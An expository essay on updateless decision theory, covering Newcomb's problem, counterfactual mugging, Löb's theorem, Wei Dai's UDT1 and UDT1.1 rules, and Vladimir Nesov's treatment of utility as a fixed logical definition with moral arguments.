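# Logical counterfactuals and the representation of utility in updateless decision theory

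## Updateless decision theory and the logic it uses

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. The usual approach assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent then takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. This approach leaves open what the agent should assume about the rest of the world when it supposes that it takes a given option, and much of the disagreement between decision theories is about that assumption.

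Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories on which an agent picks the policy that looks best by its prior beliefs, without first discarding possibilities its observations rule out. A policy maps every input the agent might receive to an output. Wei Dai set out the idea in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong; the name came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, identify two ideas in UDT. First, the agent compares whole policies instead of single actions. Second, when it considers a different choice, it supposes that its decision algorithm gives a different output everywhere that algorithm runs. They credit the second idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently.

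### Newcomb's problem

Most of the motivation for UDT comes from a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs as follows.

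| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent does. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent should therefore take one box, and the same holds for any accuracy above 50.05%.

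Causal decision theory instead uses the probability that a state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act. The agent's choice cannot affect whether the million is already in the box. If p is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every p.

The obvious objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even someone who finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, but maintain that taking one box is irrational once the contents of the boxes are fixed. Both sides therefore agree about which sort of agent does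 well, but disagree about whether that settles what the agent should do.

The disagreement is clearer when the agent is a computer program. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory holds the other program's probability of cooperating fixed at some p, calculates 2p for cooperation and 2p + 1 for defection, and recommends defection. But two of the four outcomes in that calculation are impossible, because identical deterministic programs give the same output on the same input. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal reasoning ignores a logical constraint. The programs' outputs are logically dependent, meaning that one mathematical fact (what the copy does) varies with another (what the agent does) without any causal influence between them.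 The output of a predictor who runs the agent's code depends on the agent's choice in the same way. Saying that an agent facing such a predictor "would have had $1,000 more" assumes that its code gives one output in the prediction and another at the boxes.

### Choosing the policy beforehand

The case for policies starts from the fact that causal decision theory recommends different things at different times to an agent whose preferences never change. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmailer who can predict what the agent will do. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost both parties $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent less than refusing, so causal decision theory recommends paying. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus.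 But if the agent could bind itself before the blackmailer looked at its code, causal decision theory would recommend binding itself to refuse, and even paying for the chance to do so.

Evidential decision theory has a similar weakness. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher learns whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential agent that receives the message pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Under the agent's initial beliefs, a policy of paying loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, an expected loss of $100.2 million. A policy of refusing loses $150 million only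 when there is a scandal, an expected loss of $0.6 million.

An updateless agent makes this second comparison. It scores every policy using its prior, picks the best, and only then looks up the action that policy assigns to what it has observed. It doesn't need to commit in advance, because it already acts as it would have committed to act. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this method does no worse than updating first, because "do whatever looks best given what I have seen" is itself one of the available policies, so the best policy scores at least as well.

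An updateless plan is at least as good as any other when plans are judged by the agent's prior. But the agent may later know that following the plan will cost it money. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, is designed to put the agent in this uncomfortable position. It is disputed whether an agent should care how good its plan looked before it learned what it now knows, and the "at least as good" argument assumes that it should.

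An agent that chooses policies still needs to account for logical dependence. Suppose the blackmailer holds a copy of the agent's original code, made before the agent could modify itself. On a causal view, the agent's choice has no effect on how that copy behaves, so even an agent that compares policies has no reason to refuse. It has a reason to refuse only if it treats its own choice and the copy's as one mathematical fact.

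### One program, one output

Dai asks how a decision algorithm should choose its output Y, given access to its own source code S and an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data. Answering "run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S should be. Dai proposes considering what follows from S returning Y on input X instead of something else. Any program that calls S with that input will receive Y, and so will any program that calls a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S. Dai can then treat the physical universe as another program that contains S.

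The agent program, written agent(), is the deterministic program whose output is the agent's action. The world program describes the decision problem, contains or depends on the agent program, and returns an outcome or a utility. For Newcomb's problem, a world program can call agent() once to determine what goes in the opaque box and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. If agent() has no parameters, it is a constant program, and its code alone determines its output, just as 6 × 7 determines 42.

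That makes comparing actions puzzling. Suppose agent() returns "one box". Then "agent() returns both boxes" is false in the way that 6 × 7 = 41 is, and the agent has to work out what would happen if it were true. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, contrasts this with playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to results. An agent inside its environment has no such function, and its own choice is one more fact about that environment.

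The standard tools do badly here:

- Conditional probability divides by the probability of the act. An agent that knows its own code well enough gives every act but one a probability of zero, and the division is undefined.
- Adding a little randomness makes the division possible but can give bad answers. If the agent would turn right only when a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, then conditional on turning right it is damaged, and turning right looks dreadful for reasons that have nothing to do with the road.
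- Causal intervention, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it, cuts the action loose from its causes and sets it by hand. This leaves copies and predictions of the agent where they were.
- Robert Stalnaker's account of "if it were" sentences looks at the nearest possible world where the "if" part holds. When no world makes that part true, the account counts the whole sentence as true, whatever the rest of it says.

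The agent needs a logical counterfactual, which is a claim about what would follow if a program gave an output that logic rules out. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals existed, and *Embedded Agency* still listed them as an open problem five years later.

### Theories, proofs and models

One natural response is to let the agent prove statements about its own program and act on the proofs. Some logic is needed to see what this can achieve.

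A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every step. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The theory that matters most here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. It starts from 0 and a successor operation s, so that 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). Among the axioms listed in *Predicate logic*, a set of lecture notes, are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). These suffice to prove that 1 + 1 = 2:

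s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0) = s(s(0)).

PA also has an induction axiom for each property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and s(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. For example, the natural numbers and the integers are both models of the theory of orderings with one added axiom, that everything has something greater than it. "There is a least element" is true of the naturals and false of the integers, so this theory can neither prove nor refute it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that a first-order theory, such as those at issue here, proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. This is the completeness theorem, which opens Gitman's *Logic I*.

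PA can prove each step of any finite computation. If agent() halts and returns 1, PA proves that it returns 1, and agent() returns 1 in every model of PA. So no model of PA can serve as the alternative world in which a halting agent does something else.

A definition also differs from its value. "The last digit of 7¹⁰⁰" defines a specific number, though most readers will have to work out which one. (7⁴ is 2401, which ends in 1, and 7¹⁰⁰ is the 25th power of that, so the value is 1.) The numeral "1" is a different definition with the same value. Logicians call facts about the text syntactic and facts about what it denotes semantic. An agent can have the full text of a definition in its memory without knowing what number it denotes. Similarly, it can have its own source code in memory without knowing what action that code will produce.

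In formal logic, "if A then B" usually stands for the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. The conditional is therefore true whenever A is false, so "if 2 + 2 = 5, then 7 is even" and "if 2 + 2 = 5, then 7 is odd" are both true. Now suppose agent() returns "one box". Then "if agent() takes both boxes, the payoff is $1,000" and "if agent() takes both boxes, the payoff is ten billion dollars" are both true, and PA can prove both. A provable conditional of this kind gives the real payoff for the action the agent takes, but it may give any payoff for the other actions.

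### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

An agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour has to reason about what the search will find, and therefore about provability. PA can express statements about provability because sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers. We write □A for the arithmetical sentence which states, under this code, that PA proves A. The sentence ¬□(0 ≠ 0) expresses that PA is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 ≠ 0.

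By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PA, if consistent, therefore cannot prove ¬□(0 ≠ 0). Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a stronger theory, which cannot prove its own consistency either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that this limit is relative to the system, and a different theory may well prove what PA cannot. But an agent that reasons only in PA can never rule out that its search will find a proof of something false.

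Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a general result, now called Löb's theorem: if a theory such as PA proves "if A is provable, then A", it proves A. PA therefore proves "if A is provable, then A" only for sentences A that it already proves. This is surprising because the implication means only that A is true if PA proves it.

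The proof follows *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* and uses three facts about PA. First, if PA proves A, it also proves □A. Second, PA proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. Third, PA proves □A → □□A. Now suppose that PA proves □A → A.

1. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence S which PA proves equivalent to □S → A. In effect S reads "if I am provable, then A".
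2. PA therefore proves S → (□S → A), and by the facts above it proves □S → (□□S → □A).
3. Since PA also proves □S → □□S, it proves □S → □A.
4. Together with the assumption □A → A, this gives □S → A.
5. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so PA has proved S. It therefore proves □S, and from step 4 it proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove "if 0 ≠ 0 is provable, then 0 ≠ 0", and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 ≠ 0.

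Suppose a program searches through PA's proofs in order and returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. PA can prove from the code that if such a proof exists, the program returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the program does return 1, so the search finds a proof and the program returns 1. If both 1s in the code were 2s, the program would return 2 by the same reasoning. Neither output is better, and in each case the proof is correct only because the program acts on it. In the five-and-ten problem, the same mechanism can lead an agent to take $5 when it could have had $10.

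### What the agent wants and what it can find out

Dai's post leaves two large problems open. The first is how to translate people's preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about a program that contains the agent. Utility could attach to the way such programs run or to sentences of a formal language, or it could be a single number with a fixed definition whose value the agent does not know. Each choice gives the agent something different to compute. The second problem is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that the agent could settle with enough computation. An agent with limited time cannot be sure what follows from its own output. A working version of UDT therefore has to specify what the agent's utility attaches to, and how the agent learns what that utility depends on when all but one of the actions it compares are logically impossible.

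## Utility over the histories of programs

Dai's 2009 proposal defines an agent's utility over the execution histories of a list of programs. An execution history is the complete step-by-step record of a program's run. The programs represent everything the agent cares about, and one of them can be the physical universe.

### The original rule

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the programmer writes two things into the decision algorithm S. One is a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. The other is a utility function U, which takes a vector E = ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩ and returns a number. Here E1 is a possible execution history of P1, E2 is a possible history of P2, and so on down the list. When S receives an input X, it chooses its output like this:

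1. For each possible output Y, it looks inside the programs and forms a probability distribution P_Y over the vectors. P_Y(E) is the probability that the programs run as E describes if S returns Y on input X.
2. For each Y, it calculates the expected utility Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summing over all the vectors E.
3. It returns the Y with the highest total.

Under this rule, the input X only determines which of S's outputs the agent is deciding. The agent does not drop the programs that its observations contradict.

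In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister restates the rule more formally and calls this version UDT1. He writes the distribution as a nonnegative function M(X, Y, E) that must sum to 1 over E for every pair of X and Y. The vectors range over histories that each program might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". That qualification is needed because a deterministic program with no outside input has only one history. If S in fact returns Y, exactly one vector describes what happens, and an agent with unlimited time would give it probability 1. The rule also requires a distribution for every output that S doesn't return.

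### What the mathematical intuition has to supply

Dai calls the source of these distributions a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He doesn't say how it works, but his examples indicate what it has to get right. If a program calls S itself, the agent only has to trace what the program does with the output, but if the program calls an equivalent subroutine, the agent first has to notice the equivalence. A subroutine might also match S only partly, by returning just the first bit of S's output or by agreeing with S on some inputs and not on others. McAllister adds that the intuition doesn't need the full source code of every program, as long as it has enough to estimate how the programs' histories vary with S's output.

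The formal conditions on M are weak. An M that treats every predictor as independent of S satisfies them, and an agent with that M takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A programmer could always write an M that leads the agent to take any given action. Because M contains all the logical counterfactuals, UDT1 by itself doesn't imply taking one box, but it does when combined with an M in which the prediction varies with S's output.

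### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first worked example is Nesov's counterfactual mugging. Omega, a predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads.

Dai writes this as a program P that takes the coin's result as input and starts the agent with a balance of $100. P("heads") calls S("heads") and subtracts 100 if the answer is "give $100". P("tails") runs Omega's prediction of S("heads") and adds 10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent's utility is the average of its final balances in P("heads") and P("tails"). With a perfect predictor, the balances are as follows.

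| Output of S("heads") | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | 100 |

The agent gives Omega the $100. An agent that updated on seeing heads would discard P("tails"), compare losing $0 with losing $100, and refuse. S may ignore a program only when the program never calls S on the current input and is logically independent of S's output on that input. P("tails") never calls S("heads"), but S must still consider it because its history depends on Omega's prediction, which depends on what S("heads") returns.

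The predictor need not be very accurate. Let q be the probability that Omega predicts "give" if S gives, and r the probability that it predicts "give" if S refuses. Giving is worth 50 + 5,000q and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000r, so giving is better whenever q exceeds r by more than one percentage point. Both probabilities come from the agent's mathematical intuition, and the agent refuses if its intuition sets them equal.

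Many people find the payment absurd. A commenter on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, another of Dai's 2009 posts, argues that the game is over once the coin has landed heads, and that paying cannot earn anything in the other branch. That is true of the agent's balance in the heads branch, but Dai's U counts both balances, and the agent keeps that U after seeing the coin. The calculation therefore can't persuade someone who denies that the agent should go on caring about the tails branch. The case becomes harder if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, since one of the branches is then logically impossible.

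### When the rule agrees with updating

Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if the ball is white. The program runs over the 10! orders in which the balls can come out, and the agent wants the highest average score.

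The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent says 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red, then 3/8 if the second was also red. A Bayesian would get the same numbers by updating on each draw, but the agent gets them without discarding any order.

This is because the answer S gives after a sequence of draws affects the score only in orders that begin with that sequence. The other orders add the same amount whatever that answer is, so they don't affect which answer is best. Among the orders that do begin with the sequence, if k of the m balls left are red, the average score for stating p is (k/m) log p + (1 − k/m) log(1 − p), which is highest at p = k/m. The result differs in the mugging because the agent's output on heads affects what happens on tails.

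### Choosing the whole mapping at once

UDT1 chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai had assumed that this would produce the best policy, but in February 2010 he found a case where it doesn't. In his example, Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

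The copy with the number 1 must work out what S(1) = A implies about S(2). If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and both options look worthless. If it implies S(2) = B, then S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and both options look equally good. The copy might as well choose A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

UDT1 can succeed with a suitable M. Suppose that on input 1, M assigns probability 1 to the other copy choosing B, and on input 2, it assigns probability 1 to the other copy choosing A. The copies then choose differently. But nothing in the problem favours this M over the one with A and B swapped, so whoever supplies M has already solved the coordination problem by choosing between them.

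In Dai's fix, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a policy before considering its input. It calculates the expected utility of every policy f, Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where M(f, E) is now the probability that the programs run as E describes if the agent implements f. It then returns the output that the best policy assigns to its input. In the copying case there are four policies. Two give both copies the same answer and earn nothing. The other two, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2", are equally good. Since both copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way and choose the same policy. If it is "A on 1, B on 2", the first copy says A, the second says B, and each gets $10.

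*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives a case with a single agent. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. UDT1 can choose the $10 if its prior treats the two answers as independent and gives only a 20% chance that the simulated agent says $20. Saying $20 then has an expected value of $4, while saying $10 has an expected value of $8. UDT1.1 compares whole policies instead, and always says $20 because "$20 either way" earns the most.

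UDT1.1 requires a lot of computation, at least when the agent searches by brute force. With two outputs and 20 possible inputs, there are over a million policies. But as McAllister points out, the calculation doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the winning policy has to do it only once. The fix also relies on the copies having the same code and the same preferences. Different agents that want different things have no common policy to optimise, and Dai took the copying case as a sign that logical correlation alone may be too weak to produce good outcomes among such agents.

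### Probability or caring

Where do the weights of one half in the mugging come from? Suppose that what the agent wants from one program never depends on what happens in another. Then, Dai notes, its preferences amount to a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each one:

U(E) = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …

The rule uses only the product of each weight and its utility, so w1 need not be the probability that P1 is the real universe, although that is the obvious reading. In the mugging, both weights are 0.5 and both utilities equal the balance. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, and the utilities were 0.625 and 2.5 times the balance, the products and every decision would be the same. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices which part of the product is belief and which part is desire.

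In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four interpretations of the weights. They could be beliefs about which possible world is the real one. If all the worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about it.

Dai thinks all four interpretations share a problem: the weights look arbitrary. A prior is supposed to describe total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. For example, one standard proposal weights each world by how likely a universal computer is to produce it from random input, but the weights then depend on which universal computer one picks. Dai leans towards the caring interpretation because people expect values to be somewhat arbitrary, but don't expect that of beliefs held in total ignorance. He grants that this may only reclassify the difficulty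 as one more hard problem about values.

A commenter objects that if the weights are only a matter of caring, one could choose to care about worlds in which everything goes well. Dai replies that people don't have that prior and can't adopt it at will. If someone proved to you that every possible world is real, would you put all your money into lottery tickets? If not, you already care more about simple, orderly worlds. This reply is in effect an appeal to preferences people already have. It answers the objection that a given agent could adopt any weights, but it gives no reason why an agent with strange weights would be making a mistake.

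### Preferences that do not split

The weighted sum is a special case. U takes the whole vector, so the value of a history in one program can depend on what happens in another. *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* gives an example. Someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake up facing three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you press C.

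Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and each is equally likely to be the one. Write u1 for the value of what happens to the original and u2 for the value of what happens to the copy. If the total were a sum of the two, then

- u1(A) + u2(A) = 0.5 and u1(B) + u2(B) = 0.5, since two doses of the same vaccine have an even chance of working;
- u1(A) + u2(B) = 1 and u1(B) + u2(A) = 1, since one of two different vaccines is sure to work.

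The first pair of equations adds up to 1 and the second pair adds up to 2, but both pairs have the same four terms on the left, so no such u1 and u2 exist. Dai's example has both people in one world, but the arithmetic is the same if each lives in a separate program.

Preferences like these conflict with the axiom of independence when the two programs are alternative possibilities. The axiom says that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble on A or C to the same gamble on B or C, whatever C is. The standard theorem that a rational agent maximises expected utility relies on this axiom. The usual reason for accepting it is that only one possibility will be real, so what would have happened in the others shouldn't matter. Dai argued that this reason fails for uncertainty about where one is in the world, since both places are real. Nesov replied that the reason fails for uncertainty in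 general.

The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* takes this further and argues for abandoning expected utility altogether. It relies on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. An updateless agent meets the first condition but not the second, since it pays Omega because of a branch that can no longer happen, so Hammond's argument doesn't apply to it. The essay also quotes Scott Garrabrant, who wrote in 2022 that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about the worlds their observations rule out.

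However, removing one reason for an axiom does not give a reason to reject it. The essay grants that independence is nearly trivial for a reasoner who chooses once among complete plans, and UDT1.1 is close to such a reasoner. Researchers in the area also still use expected utility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of UDT and assumes it throughout. Dai's rule can avoid part of this dispute because U scores the whole vector at once, so it can express any interaction between programs, and the rule averages only over the agent's uncertainty about how the programs will run.

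### Uncertainty about mathematics

This averaging depends on Dai's assumption that an agent should treat uncertainty about a mathematical fact as it treats uncertainty about a coin, by maximising expected utility. He calls this assumption a placeholder until someone solves the problem of logical uncertainty.

Part of the problem is the agent's uncertainty about itself. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the agent can't know in advance what it will do in every possible situation, because the calculation is meant to work that out. But it does know something about its own behaviour, just as you know you are unlikely to walk into a wall. The agent has to model itself as an algorithm and use its beliefs about that algorithm's outputs to evaluate its options. The page says logical uncertainty still lacks a proper formalisation. Logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities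 to mathematical sentences and improve them over time, supply some of what the mathematical intuition needs.

### From physics to programs

Dai's other open problem is translating preferences about the world into preferences about programs. This is hard because people care about things like friends and health, while the execution history of a program that computes the universe might be a list of particle positions or field values. U has to map that history to a number that reflects those things. The agent also doesn't know which program the universe is, so U has to do this for every program on the agent's list.

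*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* considers the problem for a much simpler agent. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. An agent that lives in this grid and wants gliders can have a simple utility function that counts the gliders at each step and gives later steps less weight. Defining its utility is harder when the agent has to allow for universes that aren't the Game of Life. The post represents every possible universe as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and fixes a code for reading each sequence as a history of the grid. The new utility function finds the cells that follow the Game of Life rule and counts the gliders among them. According to the post, the choice of code makes only a limited difference, because changing it is equivalent to changing the universes' prior weights by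 a bounded factor. For human preferences, the post suggests replacing the Game of Life with the model of the world that people are born with or acquire in early childhood.

A commenter replies that most of the difficulty now lies in specifying the code. Gliders in our universe might exist as patterns in the memory of a computer running the Game of Life, and writing a code that could find them there would require solving the problem of locating high-level objects in physics. A code that allowed looser interpretations of sequences might find Game of Life histories in random noise. This criticism of the example seems right to me. The example shows what form a translated utility function could take, but not how to obtain one.

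Dai has a different worry about the prior weights, which the post takes from the Solomonoff measure. This measure favours universes that a short program can generate, and it also gives extra weight to places and times with short descriptions. Dai doubts that an agent in a universe with infinite time should care much more about a distant moment merely because its date is easy to write down. He thinks the measure may only limit how much a finite being can care about each part of reality, not determine how much it should.

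Both difficulties arise because U takes complete histories as its input, so whoever writes U must specify in advance how to score every way that every program could run. An alternative is to give the agent a fixed definition of a single number and let it work out how that number depends on its actions.

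## Utility as a fixed definition

Vladimir Nesov proposed this alternative in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). An engineer who has to control something usually starts with a function that shows how the result depends on the variables she can set. Nesov points out that an updateless agent has no such function, because neither the world program nor the agent program inside it takes any parameters. He concludes that a decision problem should define the agent and what it cares about, and leave the agent to work out how the result depends on its decision. He calls this ambient control, because the agent influences the result through every fact that depends logically on its output, not from any one location.

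### Names for the action and the utility

The construction begins with a formal theory strong enough to describe programs, such as PA or the standard axioms of set theory. Nesov adds two constant symbols to its language, each of which names a single object, as 0 does in arithmetic. A names the action the agent actually takes, and U names the utility that actually results. Axioms define each symbol. The simplest axioms for A transcribe the agent program and state that A is the number agent() returns, and the simplest axioms for U do the same with the world program. They add no new theorems about numbers, because anything the theory proves about A and U is shorthand for a longer statement about the two programs.

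Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference. Nesov's U takes no input and is just one number, whose value the agent normally doesn't know, whereas Dai's U scores every way the programs might run.

The agent proves things about U without running its definition, so the definition need not be a program. It can be any set of axioms the agent can reason from, including axioms that describe a number without giving a way to calculate it. The definition of A can also be indirect, as long as it is correct. In principle, an agent can try to influence anything that has a definition, although for many definitions the result will be the same whatever the agent does.

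The agent compares actions using moral arguments, Nesov's term for provable statements of the form "if A = X, then U = u", where X is a possible action and u is a possible utility. The agent proves as many of these as it can in the time available, then performs the action whose moral argument has the highest u.

### One number with two definitions

In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking the opaque box alone and action 2 be taking both boxes. A world program for the problem is:

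```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Another program consists of the single line "return 1000000". If the agent takes one box, this program and the previous one both return 1,000,000, but the agent can prove different things about them before it chooses.

| Definition of U | Promise if A = 1 | Promise if A = 2 | Value if the agent takes one box |
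|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb world program | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| "return 1000000" | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

An agent whose preference is the Newcomb program has a reason to take one box. An agent whose preference is "return 1000000" has no reason to prefer either action, and U would still be 1,000,000 if the agent took both boxes. If we knew only that U is 1,000,000, we couldn't tell these two agents apart. The decision problem can therefore be represented by the definition of U but not by its value.

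Nesov borrows the terms "sense" and "denotation" for this contrast. They go back to an 1892 paper by the logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished the thing a name refers to (its denotation) from the way the name presents that thing (part of its sense). Frege treated sentences as names of their truth values. In *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, Moschovakis notes that "1 + 0 = 1" and "there exist infinitely many primes" have the same denotation, because both are true, but mean different things. We also understand "there exist infinitely many twin primes" although nobody knows whether it is true. Moschovakis models the sense of a sentence as an algorithm for working out its truth value. If we extend this to numbers, the Newcomb program and "return 1000000" differ in sense, because only the Newcomb program requires computing what agent() returns.

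When Nesov first described preference as a fixed program, a commenter objected that it should be a function, because many programs compute the same function and an agent with limited resources might prove different things about each. Nesov replied that a constant program computes a single number, so there is no function to use instead, and that what matters is how the preference defines the number, not which number it is. He added that he would generalise from programs to logical theories. The commenter took a theory to be a set of sentences closed under deduction, and thought this would make the choice of preference much less arbitrary.

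But closing the set under deduction removes too many distinctions. If the agent takes one box, PA proves that the Newcomb program returns 1,000,000, because it can prove each step of a finite computation. Adding the axiom "U is what the Newcomb program returns" therefore gives the same theorems as adding "U = 1,000,000". The two preferences differ only in which theorems the agent can reach before it has to act. So, as the commenter originally worried, two wordings that a person would regard as the same preference could still lead a limited agent to different actions.

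### What the agent must not know before it chooses

An agent that works this way can't know its own action in advance. Suppose its theory is consistent and it proves A = 2 with time to spare.

1. From A = 2, it can prove A ≠ 1.
2. It can therefore prove "if A = 1, then U = 100,000,000", because the "if" part is false.
3. This promise is higher than any other, so the agent performs action 1.
4. The agent program has now halted with output 1, so the theory proves A = 1.
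5. The theory proves both A = 1 and A = 2, so it is inconsistent after all.

If the agent's theory is consistent, the agent therefore can't prove which action it will take while it still has time to exploit the proof. Adding the true statement A = 2 to its axioms wouldn't help, because the agent would then take action 1 and make the statement false.

Knowing the utility causes similar trouble. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem proves early on that U = 1,000,000. By tracing the world program, it also proves "if A = 2, then U = 1,000". Together these imply that if A = 2, then U is both 1,000 and 1,000,000. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can prove "if A = 2, then U = 100,000,000". It therefore takes both boxes, which makes A = 2 true and the theory inconsistent again.

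This second argument requires a moral argument that assigns an action a utility other than the known one. If the preference is "return 1000000", the agent can know the value of U without trouble, but only because every action yields the same utility, so there is nothing to decide.

Nesov uses this ignorance to explain why an agent seems to face several possible worlds. An agent that will take one box can prove that taking both would yield 1,000. Its theory can refute the description of a world where it takes both and gets 1,000, but the description looks consistent to the agent because it can't yet prove which of its moral arguments have a false "if" part. The description would no longer look consistent to an agent that could prove everything its theory proves, so in this construction an agent can compare actions partly because its reasoning is limited.

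Both arguments assume that the agent keeps looking for better promises after its discovery, and that its possible utilities include one high enough to beat the promises it already has. They would not apply to an agent that proved A = 2 in the last step of its search and then performed action 2. Nesov excludes this case with the condition that the agent "isn't out of time", and he listed making that condition precise as an open problem.

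### Actions and utilities as text

The agent can't perform A directly, because "do whatever you actually do" correctly describes every action and so is useless as an instruction. The agent needs a list of formulas that it recognises by their text and knows how to carry out. In Nesov's example, the formulas "2+2" and "5" might both make the agent pull the second lever, while "4" and "A" do nothing. Although 2+2 and 4 denote the same number, the agent responds to a formula's text and can't see what the formula denotes.

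If any formula could count as a possible action, "if A = A, then U = U" would be a moral argument, even though it is always provable and gives no guidance. When possible actions must come from the list, the agent proves statements that connect A with each listed formula, chooses a formula, and carries it out. The theory also proves which listed formula equals A, but the agent doesn't reach that proof before it acts.

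Possible utilities need to be recognisable too, because the agent has to rank them. Suppose it proved that action 1 yields "the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰" and action 2 yields "2". Both formulas denote definite numbers, but the agent would have to do more arithmetic to see that action 2 is better. Writing utilities as numerals avoids this, as does using any other set of formulas that the agent can order by inspection.

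### Recovering the utility function

The two moral arguments in Newcomb's problem can be combined into one function, with F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. Nesov calls F a utility function if it meets two conditions:

- the agent proves F(A) = U;
- for each possible action X, the agent can prove F(X) = Z for some possible utility Z.

Without the condition on F(X), a function that returned U for every input would qualify. F(A) = U would then be trivially provable, but the agent couldn't turn F(2) into a number it could rank.

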